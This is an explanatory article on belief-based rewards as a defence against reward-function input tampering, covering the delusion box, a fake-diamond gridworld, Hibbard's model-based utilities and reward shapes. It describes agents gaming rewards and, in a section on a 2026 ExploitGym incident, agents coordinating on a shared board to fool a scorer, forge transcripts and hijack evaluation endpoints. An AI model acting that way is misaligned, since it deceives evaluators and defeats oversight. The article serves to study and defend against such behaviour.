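# Belief-based rewards as a defence against tampering with an agent's observations

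## How an agent can gain reward by corrupting its observations

A belief-based reward depends on what an artificial agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. Bill Hibbard proposed the idea in 2012 because an agent whose reward depends on sensor readings can often raise its reward by interfering with the sensors, without doing the task. This failure arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring in a numerical reward. The designer writes or trains a reward function, a rule that turns information about the world into a number, instead of telling the program how to do the task. The program then searches for whatever behaviour makes the total of those numbers large.

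*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so the car stops driving.

### States, observations and beliefs

The state is how the world actually is at a given time, including the facts relevant to the task, such as the car's location. The observation is what the sensors report at that time, here the coordinates from the receiver. An observation depends on both the state and the condition of the sensor, so the agent can change what it observes by tampering with the sensor. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a new reward. The agent's policy determines, for every history of past actions and observations,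 what the agent does next or how likely it is to take each action. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a plain Markov decision process the agent sees the state directly, whereas in a partially observable one (a POMDP) it receives only an observation o, which has probability P(o | s) in state s.

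In textbook POMDPs, the reward still depends on the true state. A designer cannot arrange this in a real system, because her reward function is software that gets its information through sensors. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The car, for example, received the maximum observed reward while its intended reward was zero. When the reward function computes the observed reward from what the sensors show, the reward is observation-based.

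Since the agent cannot look at the state, it has to infer it. Its belief is a probability distribution over states, given everything it has done and observed so far, and Bayes' rule is the way to keep that distribution up to date. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s).

The sum is a forecast that carries the old belief forward through the action. The factor in front then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the car's forecast gives a 0.3 probability that it has arrived, and its receiver reports arrival with probability 0.9 if it has arrived and 0.1 if it has not. If the receiver reports arrival, the two products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the new probability that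 the car has arrived is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

The probabilities "nine in ten" and "one in ten" make up the car's observation model, which describes how likely each observation is in each state, including after the car has interfered with a sensor. This model is inside the agent and may be wrong. The observation function is the actual relation between the world and the sensor readings, and the agent changes it when it tampers with a receiver or a camera. The agent's predictive model forms beliefs and forecasts the results of actions. If the agent is a neural network, it has no explicit distribution over states, and an internal summary of the history serves as its belief.

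### Which goals a causal diagram can rule out

An agent may break its sensors even if nobody designed it to value breaking them. Interference can be an instrumental goal, which the agent has reason to pursue because it leads to more reward. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for an event to be such a goal: the agent can cause the event, and the event increases the agent's observed reward.

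Causal influence diagrams help identify an agent's instrumental goals. A square node stands for a decision of the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary. Solid arrows show what causally affects what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides. Influence travels only in the direction of the arrows, so an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence some quantity X only if X lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. Weather may affect how soon the car arrives, but no arrow runs from the car's decisions to the weather, so changing the weather cannot be one of its instrumental goals. The car might be able to scratch its own paint, but if no path leads from the paint to the reward, it has no instrumental goal to do so.

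The test can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. If the diagram has no path from X to Y, there is no influence to exploit, but an arrow from X to Y means only that Y can depend on X. For example, a reward function that gave the same reward for every GPS reading would still have an arrow into it from the receiver, yet the car would gain nothing by falsifying the reading. Proving that an instrumental goal exists requires looking at the actual probabilities and rewards.

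If a quantity O can affect an agent's rewards only through the agent's own later actions, then the agent's only instrumental goal regarding O is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a traffic report that the car uses to choose its route affects the reward only through the car's steering, so the car has reason to want the report accurate and none to falsify it. The GPS reading, however, also feeds the reward function. It can therefore affect the reward without going through the car's decisions, and a false reading can yield as much reward as a true one.

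### Tampering with the reward function, tampering with observations, and gaming

The stalled car is a case of observation tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call "RF-input tampering" (RF for reward function). The agent changes how the reward function's observations depend on the state. The code that computes the reward is unchanged and runs as written, but the information it receives is false.

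In reward function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself. The car would do this by rewriting the code that turns coordinates into reward, or by interfering with the human feedback that trains that code. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of the video game Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game; a capable agent could use it to set its own score. They also give the example of rats in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, which could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode and forgot to eat and sleep. One remedy is to have the agent judge future events by its current reward function, so it sees no value in rewriting that function, but this does not help a car with a faulty receiver.

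An agent can game a badly specified reward without interfering with anything. Suppose the designer rewards the car for getting within fifty metres of the address, measured in a straight line, and the car parks on the motorway behind the house. The receiver is accurate and the code is intact, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

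Everitt and colleagues class observation tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a corrupted input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. The two are worth separating because a better-specified reward function may still give the wrong reward when a reading is false. An agent tampers with its observations when it pushes the relation between its surroundings and its sensor readings beyond the intended range of variation. A robot that turns its head also changes the relation between the room and its camera image, but this isn't tampering because its designer expected it.

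Whether an observation is corrupted has to be judged by its relation to the facts the task is about. If an agent holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the image and the full state of the world hasn't changed. But the image is now useless for learning the facts the designer cares about.

Observation tampering is also awkward to check for. A designer can test her reward function on any string of bits, but she cannot as easily put the world into any state to see the resulting sensor readings.

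A recent case involved both gaming and tampering. In July 2026 OpenAI was running models as agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Most of the agents involved gamed the test by working out the flag from the benchmark's public code, which made this easy. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, some had read the benchmark's paper and code and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they turned their attention to the scorer. The outside evaluation group METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board. Agents used it to coordinate projects to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and they researched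 ways to forge, edit or delete the transcripts of their own runs.

Forging a transcript is attempted observation tampering because the scoring rule stays the same but the record it is applied to no longer matches what the agent did. Altering the scorer would be reward function tampering, and OpenAI's technical report does mention attempts to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container. According to the same report, on 19 July an agent replaced the listeners of a live challenge container with its own and so took control of evaluation endpoints to which other agents were connecting. An agent could use control of such a channel for tampering, though the report records no false score that resulted. The forgeries achieved nothing either, because OpenAI's scorer did not check for the intended flaw and none of the observed attempts to alter the record of an agent's tool use reached the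 logs that the graders read. These were also evaluation runs, so the agents stood to gain a test score, not a training reward. The incident is evidence that current models will try to tamper with a grader's inputs when they think it necessary, but it is not an example of a model being rewarded for doing so.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied a theoretical version of the problem long before these models existed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they asked what an agent would do with complete control over its own inputs. They placed a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: an ordinary action in the world and a small program for the box to run. The box applies the program to each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the program leaves every observation unchanged.

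Ring and Orseau's four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent. AIXI begins with a prior probability for every computable environment, discards the environments that conflict with what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for showing what an agent would do if its intelligence were not limited. The four agents all work this way, but they differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

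The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. It programs the box to replace that number with a constant 1. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still sees the world as well as before.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and it halves the value of success with every step of delay. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. Because delay reduces the value of success, this is attractive even when the agent is far from sure that the box exists. If honest work takes l steps and the faked sequence takes k, the agent will use the box at the latest when its probability for a box exceeds 2^(k − l). If l is 10 and k is 3, this threshold is 1/128, which is less than one per cent.

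A prediction-seeking agent, whose utility comes from correctly predicting its next observation, also ends up using the box. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments the agent still considers possible, and it takes fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn exactly what the world behind it is like. Once the agent thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to replace its real observations, which it might predict wrongly, with a predictable stream.

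The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It seeks observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, so it favours what it cannot predict. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, and using the box would keep it from ever narrowing the candidates down to the true one. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its true environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The drawback of this defence is that an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular interest in other tasks, such as driving someone to an address.

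For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument comes with a number. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and let r be its average reward from honest work, with all values averaged over the period for which it plans. If it tries the box and there is one, it gets 1. If there is none, assume the worst, that it gets nothing. Trying the box is then worth at least P(DB). Honest work brings r if there is a box, and if there is none, assume the best, that it brings the full 1. Honest work is then worth at most

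P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P(DB) exceeds this quantity. Moving both terms with P(DB) to one side gives P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that gets half the maximum reward by honest work, r = 0.5, will use the box once it is about 67 per cent sure that there is one (1/1.5 ≈ 0.67), the point at which both options are worth 0.67. The threshold rises to about 91 per cent with r = 0.9 and falls to 50 per cent with r = 0. A higher reward for honest work means the agent must be more confident before it uses the box, but for any r below 1 a sufficiently confident agent will use it.

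The agent switches at this threshold at the latest, because both assumptions behind it favour honest work. If honest work instead gave a reward of 0.5 whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt still gave none, the agent would switch as soon as P(DB) passed 0.5.

Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, would not prevent the agent from using the box. They also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because losing its code is the only thing that can still reduce its reward. An agent that has taken over its inputs may therefore still act to protect its code.

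### Fake diamonds on the camera

The delusion box gives the agent full control over its observations at once. Everitt and colleagues built a smaller example that shows the tampering step by step. Their gridworld, a toy environment of square tiles, contains rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent moves an object by walking into it. In the basic version, the agent's reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, and the reward function reads both numbers directly from the state.

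The version with observation tampering restricts the agent's view to four tiles, up and to the right of it. The reward is now based on the number of diamonds in the agent's latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles alter what the agent observes. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to a tile in the agent's field of view, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped over part of a camera lens. An attempt to add a fifth fake removes them all.

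The agent is supposed to push the diamond into the goal area. However, it gets the most reward by visiting the diamond-faking tile until all four observed tiles show a diamond, then walking to the goal area and looking at it, without needing to move the real diamond.

In the causal influence diagram the agent's first action, A₁, has two routes to the next reward, R₂. The honest one is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂: the action changes the state, the camera records the change, and the reward function pays for the record. The other runs through the observation function, which Everitt and colleagues write as Θᴼ:

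A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Here the action changes how the camera responds to the world, which alters the observation and, through it, the reward. This path does not involve the positions of the diamonds. From it, Everitt and colleagues conclude (Claim 6) that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function. The diagram can show only that such a goal is possible. In the gridworld, the agent does have this goal, because its reward is highest when the lens is full of fake diamonds.

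To keep the formalism small, Everitt and colleagues let the agent and the reward function share a single observation, which slightly discourages tampering in the example. An agent that covers its lens with pictures of diamonds can no longer see the rocks in its way, and it may need to see them to earn reward later. The diagram represents this effect as the path Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁, from an observation to the action it informs to the reward that follows.

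An agent that corrupts its observations loses information, and how much this matters depends on how much the agent needs that information. In the gridworld it matters little, since the agent can remember the way to the goal area. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents stopped observing the world altogether, because the observations they programmed into the delusion box gave them more utility than any real ones could have.

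Even this restraint disappears if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can tape diamonds over that camera and keep its own view clear. Tampering then leaves its later decisions as well informed as before, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent could similarly overwrite the reward in its observation and leave the rest unchanged. In the OpenAI incident, a forged transcript would have misled the scorer without hiding anything from the agents.

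In all these arrangements, the agent may be able to tell that the evidence is false. In the gridworld, its action history includes its visits to the diamond-faking tile, and an agent with a good predictive model could infer from these that the diamonds in the picture are not in the goal area. But the reward function does not use that knowledge, because it only counts the diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area.

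## Writing the reward over the agent's beliefs

The agent with fake diamonds on its lens remembers putting them there, so it has enough information to discount the camera image. A belief-based reward function uses that information by taking the agent's belief as input instead of the image. It gives reward for the diamonds that the agent thinks are in the goal area.

### The basic formula

Write b(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s, and R(s) for the reward the designer would pay if she could see that the world was in state s. The simplest belief-based reward averages R over the agent's belief:

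reward = Σₛ b(s) × R(s).

If a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and an empty goal area is worth 0, the sum equals the agent's probability that the diamond is there. An agent that is 70 per cent sure receives a reward of 0.7.

This formula contains no observation, so an observation can affect the reward only by changing the belief through Bayes' rule. The observation model P(o | s′) used in that update has to match the camera's current condition, so an agent that has taped its camera uses the probabilities for a taped camera.

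A designer could in principle write a reward directly on the history of actions and observations, without using beliefs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that some reward of this kind is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is "prohibitively hard to use in practice". In the gridworld, such a reward would have to check how often the agent had visited the diamond-faking tile and whether a fifth fake had since cleared the lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief contains no information that the history lacks, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. A belief-based reward is more convenient because a good belief already takes these past events into account.

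### A taped camera, worked through

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.2 to the diamond being in the goal area. Its camera shows a diamond with probability 0.95 if one is there and 0.05 if not. The agent has time for one action before the reward arrives. It can push the diamond, which leaves it in the goal area with probability 0.9 wherever it started, or tape a picture of a diamond over the lens, which makes the camera always show one.

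First suppose the reward is 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond. Taping earns 1 for certain. After a push, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the agent prefers taping.

Now let the reward be the agent's belief. With the tape on, the picture of a diamond is certain to appear whether or not a diamond is there, so the new belief is

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2.

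The agent sees what it arranged to see and learns nothing from it. If it pushes instead, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.86, and the belief rises to 0.855/0.86, or about 0.994. The camera shows no diamond with probability 0.14, and the belief falls to 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. The probability-weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.9.

| Action | Expected reward, paid on observations | Expected reward, paid on beliefs |
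|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Tape the lens | 1 | 0.2 |
| Push the diamond | 0.86 | 0.9 |

Under the belief-based reward, taping the lens is worth exactly as much as doing nothing. This does not depend on the numbers. Let f(s′) be the agent's forecast for state s′ after its action but before the next observation. An observation o, which has overall probability P(o), turns this forecast into P(o | s′) × f(s′) / P(o). Averaged over all the observations that might arrive, the new belief is

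Σₒ P(o) × P(o | s′) × f(s′) / P(o) = f(s′) × Σₒ P(o | s′) = f(s′),

because the probabilities of the possible observations in any one state add up to one. The camera enters this calculation only through P(o | s′), and that term has dropped out. Whatever the agent does to its camera, it expects the next reward to equal the average of R over its forecast, and it can raise that average only by changing the world. The cancellation does need a reward that is linear in the belief, and one that paid only above some level of confidence would behave differently.

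The same calculation applies to the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which closes its eyes because it is rewarded for not seeing any messes. A robot rewarded according to how clean it believes the office is gains nothing by closing its eyes, because it still expects the mess to be there.

### Why wishful thinking earns nothing

The formula is older than the research on tampering. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses it to plan for a robot that is unsure of its location in an office building. The paper splits the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. The planning problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The reward for a belief is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability under the belief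 times that state's reward.

Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn its reward "for merely believing" that the state is a good one. A lecturer teaching from their paper asks in the slides *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, "Isn't this delusional?" Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the state estimator uses a correct model of how the world changes and how observations arise. The belief therefore gives the true probability of each state, and the reward computed from it is the true expected reward. An optimal policy for the belief problem, combined with the correct estimator, is also optimal for the original problem.

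One of their examples shows how little freedom the agent has in what it believes. A corridor has four squares, and the third from the west is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when standing on it, but the other three squares look alike. It starts out equally likely to be on any of those three. A step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end stops it. After one step east, the agent predicts that it is on the goal with probability one third. If it looks and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

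An agent whose reward is its belief that it is at the goal gains nothing by refusing to look. If that belief is one third, looking has a one-in-three chance of showing it the goal and raising its reward to 1, and a two-in-three chance of lowering its reward to 0. The average is one third, the same as if it doesn't look.

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that their planner starts with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and none of their robots interferes with its own sensors. In a tampering problem, the model must also be right about what the sensors do after the agent has interfered with them. Suppose the agent in the diamond example has learned that tape makes a diamond appear, but still interprets the picture using the numbers for a clear camera. After taping, its belief would be 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83, when it should be 0.2. Pushing, at 0.9, would still be slightly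 better, but the agent would choose the tape if pushes succeeded only 80 per cent of the time. The cancellation fails because the agent predicts the picture with one model of the camera and interprets it with another.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The agent in the diamond example knew all its probabilities from the start. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), a reply to Ring and Orseau, proposes a construction for agents that have to learn how their world works. Hibbard drew partly on introspection. He cares about his dogs' well-being, so he avoids delusions that would give him a false picture of how they are. A film on television also gives him false observations, but he knows it is make-believe, so it changes his model of make-believe worlds and not his model of the real one.

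The construction has two steps. In the first, the agent chooses a model of its environment from a set of candidate programs that include random steps. Given a history h of actions and observations, it picks the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the length of the program in bits. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Each extra bit of length halves the second factor, so a rival program one bit longer would win only if it gave the same observations a probability above 0.256.

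In the second step, the agent computes utility from the internal variables of the chosen program, q₀. Many different sequences of internal values, z, may be compatible with one history, so the utility of the history is a weighted average:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z).

If the utility depends on a single yes-or-no variable at a single time, the sum is the probability of "yes" times the utility of "yes", plus the same product for "no". This is the basic formula with probabilities from a learned model. Ring and Orseau's agents also learned models, but all four computed utility from their observations. Their result depends on this input to the utility function, and Hibbard notes that replacing their mixture of programs with a single best one would not have changed it.

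The agent can't use a model-based utility until it has a model, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility that makes it explore until a set time. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so in practice the agent would have to search a limited set of programs and settle for a good one. The designer also has to describe the variable she cares about before the agent has learned a model that contains it, and Hibbard assumes that the agent can later match her description to the right variable.

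### Two agents that leave the delusion box alone

Hibbard tested the idea by analysing two small examples on paper. The first has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. It gets a utility of 1 at each step where it correctly names the current value of r, and 0 otherwise. Its actions don't affect the three variables.

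The agent can work out during training that a world exists behind the switch. With the switch off, its two readings usually follow a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so an unobserved variable must also affect the cycle. When the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been if the switch had stayed off. Hibbard wrote a short program to check 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the shortest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues from this that the agent is very likely to learn the right model, but he does not claim to have proved it. The rare reversals of s might coincide with something else, such as the agent's own guesses, and suggest a rule that does not exist.

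Once the agent has the right model, its expected utility is the probability it assigns to the value of r it names. If it knows nothing about r, this is 0.5. It can raise this only by learning more about r, and it learns nothing about r from readings it has written itself. It therefore leaves the switch off, which is Hibbard's Proposition 3.

In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard says that the agent names r correctly in 0.99 of steps with the switch off and in 0.5 with it on. By his equations, however, an agent that leaves the switch off can be right every time, because r is an exact copy of the s it saw one step earlier. The 0.99 figure is its accuracy after a single blind step. Accuracy falls slowly from there, so most of the loss from using the box comes late. An agent that had spent seventy steps behind the switch would still be right about 72 per cent of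 the time.

The second example is a harder test because the utility concerns a variable that the agent normally sees. The variable s keeps its value for four steps and is then drawn again at random. The agent has to predict the next value of s. If it sees s clearly, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its long-run utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps its switch on, it can only guess, and its utility drops to 0.5. If Hibbard had rewarded the agent for matching the reading instead of the variable, the agent could have set every reading equal to its guess and received 1 at every step.

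The drop to 0.5 applies to an agent that never looks. Because s changes only every fourth step, the agent could look once after each draw, spend the other three steps behind the switch and still earn 0.875. It has no reason to prefer or avoid this, just as taping the camera was worth exactly as much as doing nothing. A belief-based reward removes the gain from tampering, but it deters tampering only to the extent that the agent needs the information it would lose.

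### From two examples to a general argument

Hibbard presents his results as two examples, but he also gives a general reason for them, which is that an agent has to sharpen its probabilities to maximise utility and so must keep observing. He names an exception. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything, so further observation has no value to it. Hibbard answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever be in this position. The exception is less damaging than it sounds, because the agent would still gain nothing from a false picture of its environment. But it would be indifferent to observing, so any small side benefit of blinding itself, such as saving the camera's power, could lead it to do so.

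Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turned the central point into a short theorem for an agent that takes a single action. They divide the state into two parts: the inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the delusion, meaning whatever the agent has done to its own sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then the value of an action is

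V(action) = Σ P(inner state | action) × u(inner state).

The proof takes one line. The utility is the same for every delusion, so summing over the delusions removes them from the formula. An agent that values only checkmate gains nothing from a sensor that falsely reports one. Hibbard told the researchers that his utility functions differ in spirit from these, but they think a similar argument covers both.

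The condition on the utility function is essential. Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that assigns utility to states, as the theorem requires, but whose utility is the reward signal after the delusion has altered it. This agent will always choose the delusion that sets its reward to the maximum. Defining utility over the state of the world is therefore not enough, because that state includes the state of the sensors. But if the delusion can change the utility by at most ε, the agent will still prefer honest work whenever that work is better by more than ε. In the diamond example, the gap between pushing and taping is 0.7, so the agent would still choose pushing for any ε below 0.7.

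For agents that act over many steps, the argument comes from a causal influence diagram that Everitt and colleagues included in the 2019 version of their paper. They draw the diagram from the agent's point of view, so that each node stands for what the agent believes about that variable, and they attach the rewards to the states. The tampering path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ has therefore lost its last arrow, from the camera's picture to the reward. A change to the camera can still reach a reward, but only by a longer route:

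Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The camera's picture informs the agent's next action, which changes the world, and the reward depends on the result. Every path from the camera to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the camera is to make it more informative. This is the argument for Claim 10, that such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its observations.

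In the diamond example, the agent still has an incentive to keep its view clear if it gets a second action and a second reward. If it pushes with a clear lens and then sees a diamond, it should leave the diamond where it is, and if it sees none, it should push again. Its expected reward at the second step is 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.9, or about 0.98. If someone has taped the lens, the agent cannot tell whether the first push worked, and the best it can expect is 0.9. A clear view therefore raises its expected reward by about 0.08, and it would have reason to peel the tape off if doing so reduced its reward by less than that.

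Everitt and colleagues also write out the two kinds of agent as almost identical planning algorithms. Both agents infer the present state from their history, then use the same model of the world and the camera to predict the future under each possible policy, so they are equally well informed. The observation-based agent adds up the rewards of the predicted observations, R(O), while the belief-based agent adds up those of the predicted states, R(S).

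Everitt and colleagues reject a simpler remedy, in which the agent would value future pictures according to how its camera works now. This would mirror the defence against reward function tampering, where the agent judges the future by its current reward function. Their reason is that the reward function is a program the designer can hand over, while the relation between the world and a camera image is usually very complex and outside her control.

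Claim 10 also depends on several conditions. The agent must plan with its current beliefs about future states, not with the beliefs it will hold later, which it might be able to manipulate. The diagram also gives the camera and the diamonds separate nodes, but a learned model may not separate them as clearly. Most importantly, the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but points out that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems than self-delusion. For example, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself in the head. His point holds for an agent whose model is bad in general, but an agent can understand pistols and still be wrong about how tape over a lens affects what the camera records.

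## Choosing the form of the reward

The designer can turn the agent's belief into a reward in several ways. She can average her reward over the belief, give no reward until the agent is nearly sure that it has finished, reward it for being certain, or compute the reward from the full record of its actions and observations. The choice affects what the agent gains or loses by gathering evidence. Some choices give it a reason to cover its camera, even though a faked picture still earns no reward.

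### A reward proportional to belief

Let b be the agent's probability that the diamond is in the goal area, and suppose that its reward is b. The calculation for the taped camera showed that the agent's expected belief after an observation equals its belief just before it. This holds for any kind of evidence, as long as gathering it does not move the diamond, and for a series of looks, whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to stop. For example, suppose the agent's belief is 0.2 and its camera is right 95 per cent of the time. With probability 0.23, the agent sees a diamond and its belief rises to about 0.83. Otherwise its belief falls to about 0.01, so the weighted average is still 0.2.

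Under a linear reward, looking is therefore valuable only for its effect on later actions, such as the second push in the taped-camera example.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. An agent's beliefs have this property only if it updates them correctly, and a neural network may not. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from this property to measure belief entrenchment, the tendency of a language model to move further in the direction it already leaned, regardless of the evidence. The paper treats the model's confidence at the start of its output as the prior and its confidence at the end, after reasoning or outside evidence, as the posterior. A predictable shift between the two indicates entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar condition to the sequence of answers that a language model generates for itself.

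An entrenched agent with a linear reward could expect to increase its reward just by thinking. If it already leaned towards believing in success, more thought would strengthen that belief, and so raise its reward, without any change in the world.

### Thresholds and curved rewards

A linear reward function gives the agent a reward of 0.7 when it is 70 per cent confident that the task is complete, and the agent need never find out whether it succeeded. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function could instead give a reward only when it is clear that the task is complete. The agent would then have a reason to produce a history that reveals the outcome. Whether observations can reveal the outcome also affects what the agent can represent. If its predictive model learns by forecasting observations, training encourages the model to track progress on the task only if some possible observation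 would reveal that progress.

The simplest version gives a reward of 1 if the belief is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with four others, for an agent that can look once with the 95 per cent camera before receiving the reward.

| Reward for belief b | b = 0.2, not looking | b = 0.2, looking | b = 0.85, not looking | b = 0.85, looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
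| 1 if b ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.815 |
| b² | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| √b | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5b − 4 if b ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

At a belief of 0.2, the threshold reward works as intended: the agent looks, because it can earn the reward only if it gets good news. At 0.85, its belief is already above the threshold. If it looks, there is a 0.185 probability that the camera shows no diamond, which would lower its belief to 0.23 and its reward to 0. The agent therefore prefers to cover the lens, with either a lens cap or a picture of a diamond. The picture wouldn't fool the agent, but the agent still has a reason to tamper with its observations. It also has no reason to push the diamond further in, since a belief of 0.99 earns no more reward than one of 0.85.

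An agent that updates correctly can't guarantee that it will reach the threshold by observing for longer. Suppose its belief starts at 0.2 and it stops as soon as its belief reaches 0.8. Its expected belief on stopping must still be 0.2, and this is at least 0.8 times the probability of reaching 0.8, so that probability is at most 0.25.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with b². By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several beliefs is at least its value at the average belief. The agent's average belief after looking equals its present belief, so looking can never reduce the expected value of a convex reward. The inequality reverses for a concave function such as √b, so looking can never increase the expected value of a concave reward. A threshold reward is neither convex nor concave, which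 is why the agent seeks evidence at one belief and avoids it at another.

Both convex and concave reward functions can distort the agent's choices about the task itself. If the agent's belief b that the diamond is in the right place is 0.2 and the reward is b², looking gives an expected reward of 0.16, while a blind push that raised the probability to 0.35 would give 0.12. The agent would therefore look at the diamond rather than make it more likely to be in the right place. If the reward is √b, looking gives 0.30, but letting the probability fall unobserved to 0.1 would give 0.32, so the agent would halve the chance of success to avoid looking.

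Jensen's inequality also explains why an agent with a linear reward values information when it can still act. The expected reward of any fixed plan is linear in the agent's belief. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. Observing before it chooses therefore never lowers its expected reward, as long as the observation doesn't itself reduce the reward.

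A designer can still reward only clear success by using the last reward in the table, which is zero below a belief of 0.8 and then rises linearly to 1 at certainty. This reward is convex, so the agent never has a reason to avoid evidence, and at a belief of 0.85, looking triples its expected reward. The drawback is that the agent will give up a large chance of success in exchange for confirmation. Suppose one method puts the diamond in place with probability 0.9 but leaves no way to check, while another works half the time and shows the result with certainty. Both have an expected reward of 0.5. A designer who cares more about the diamond than about proof would do better with the linear reward.

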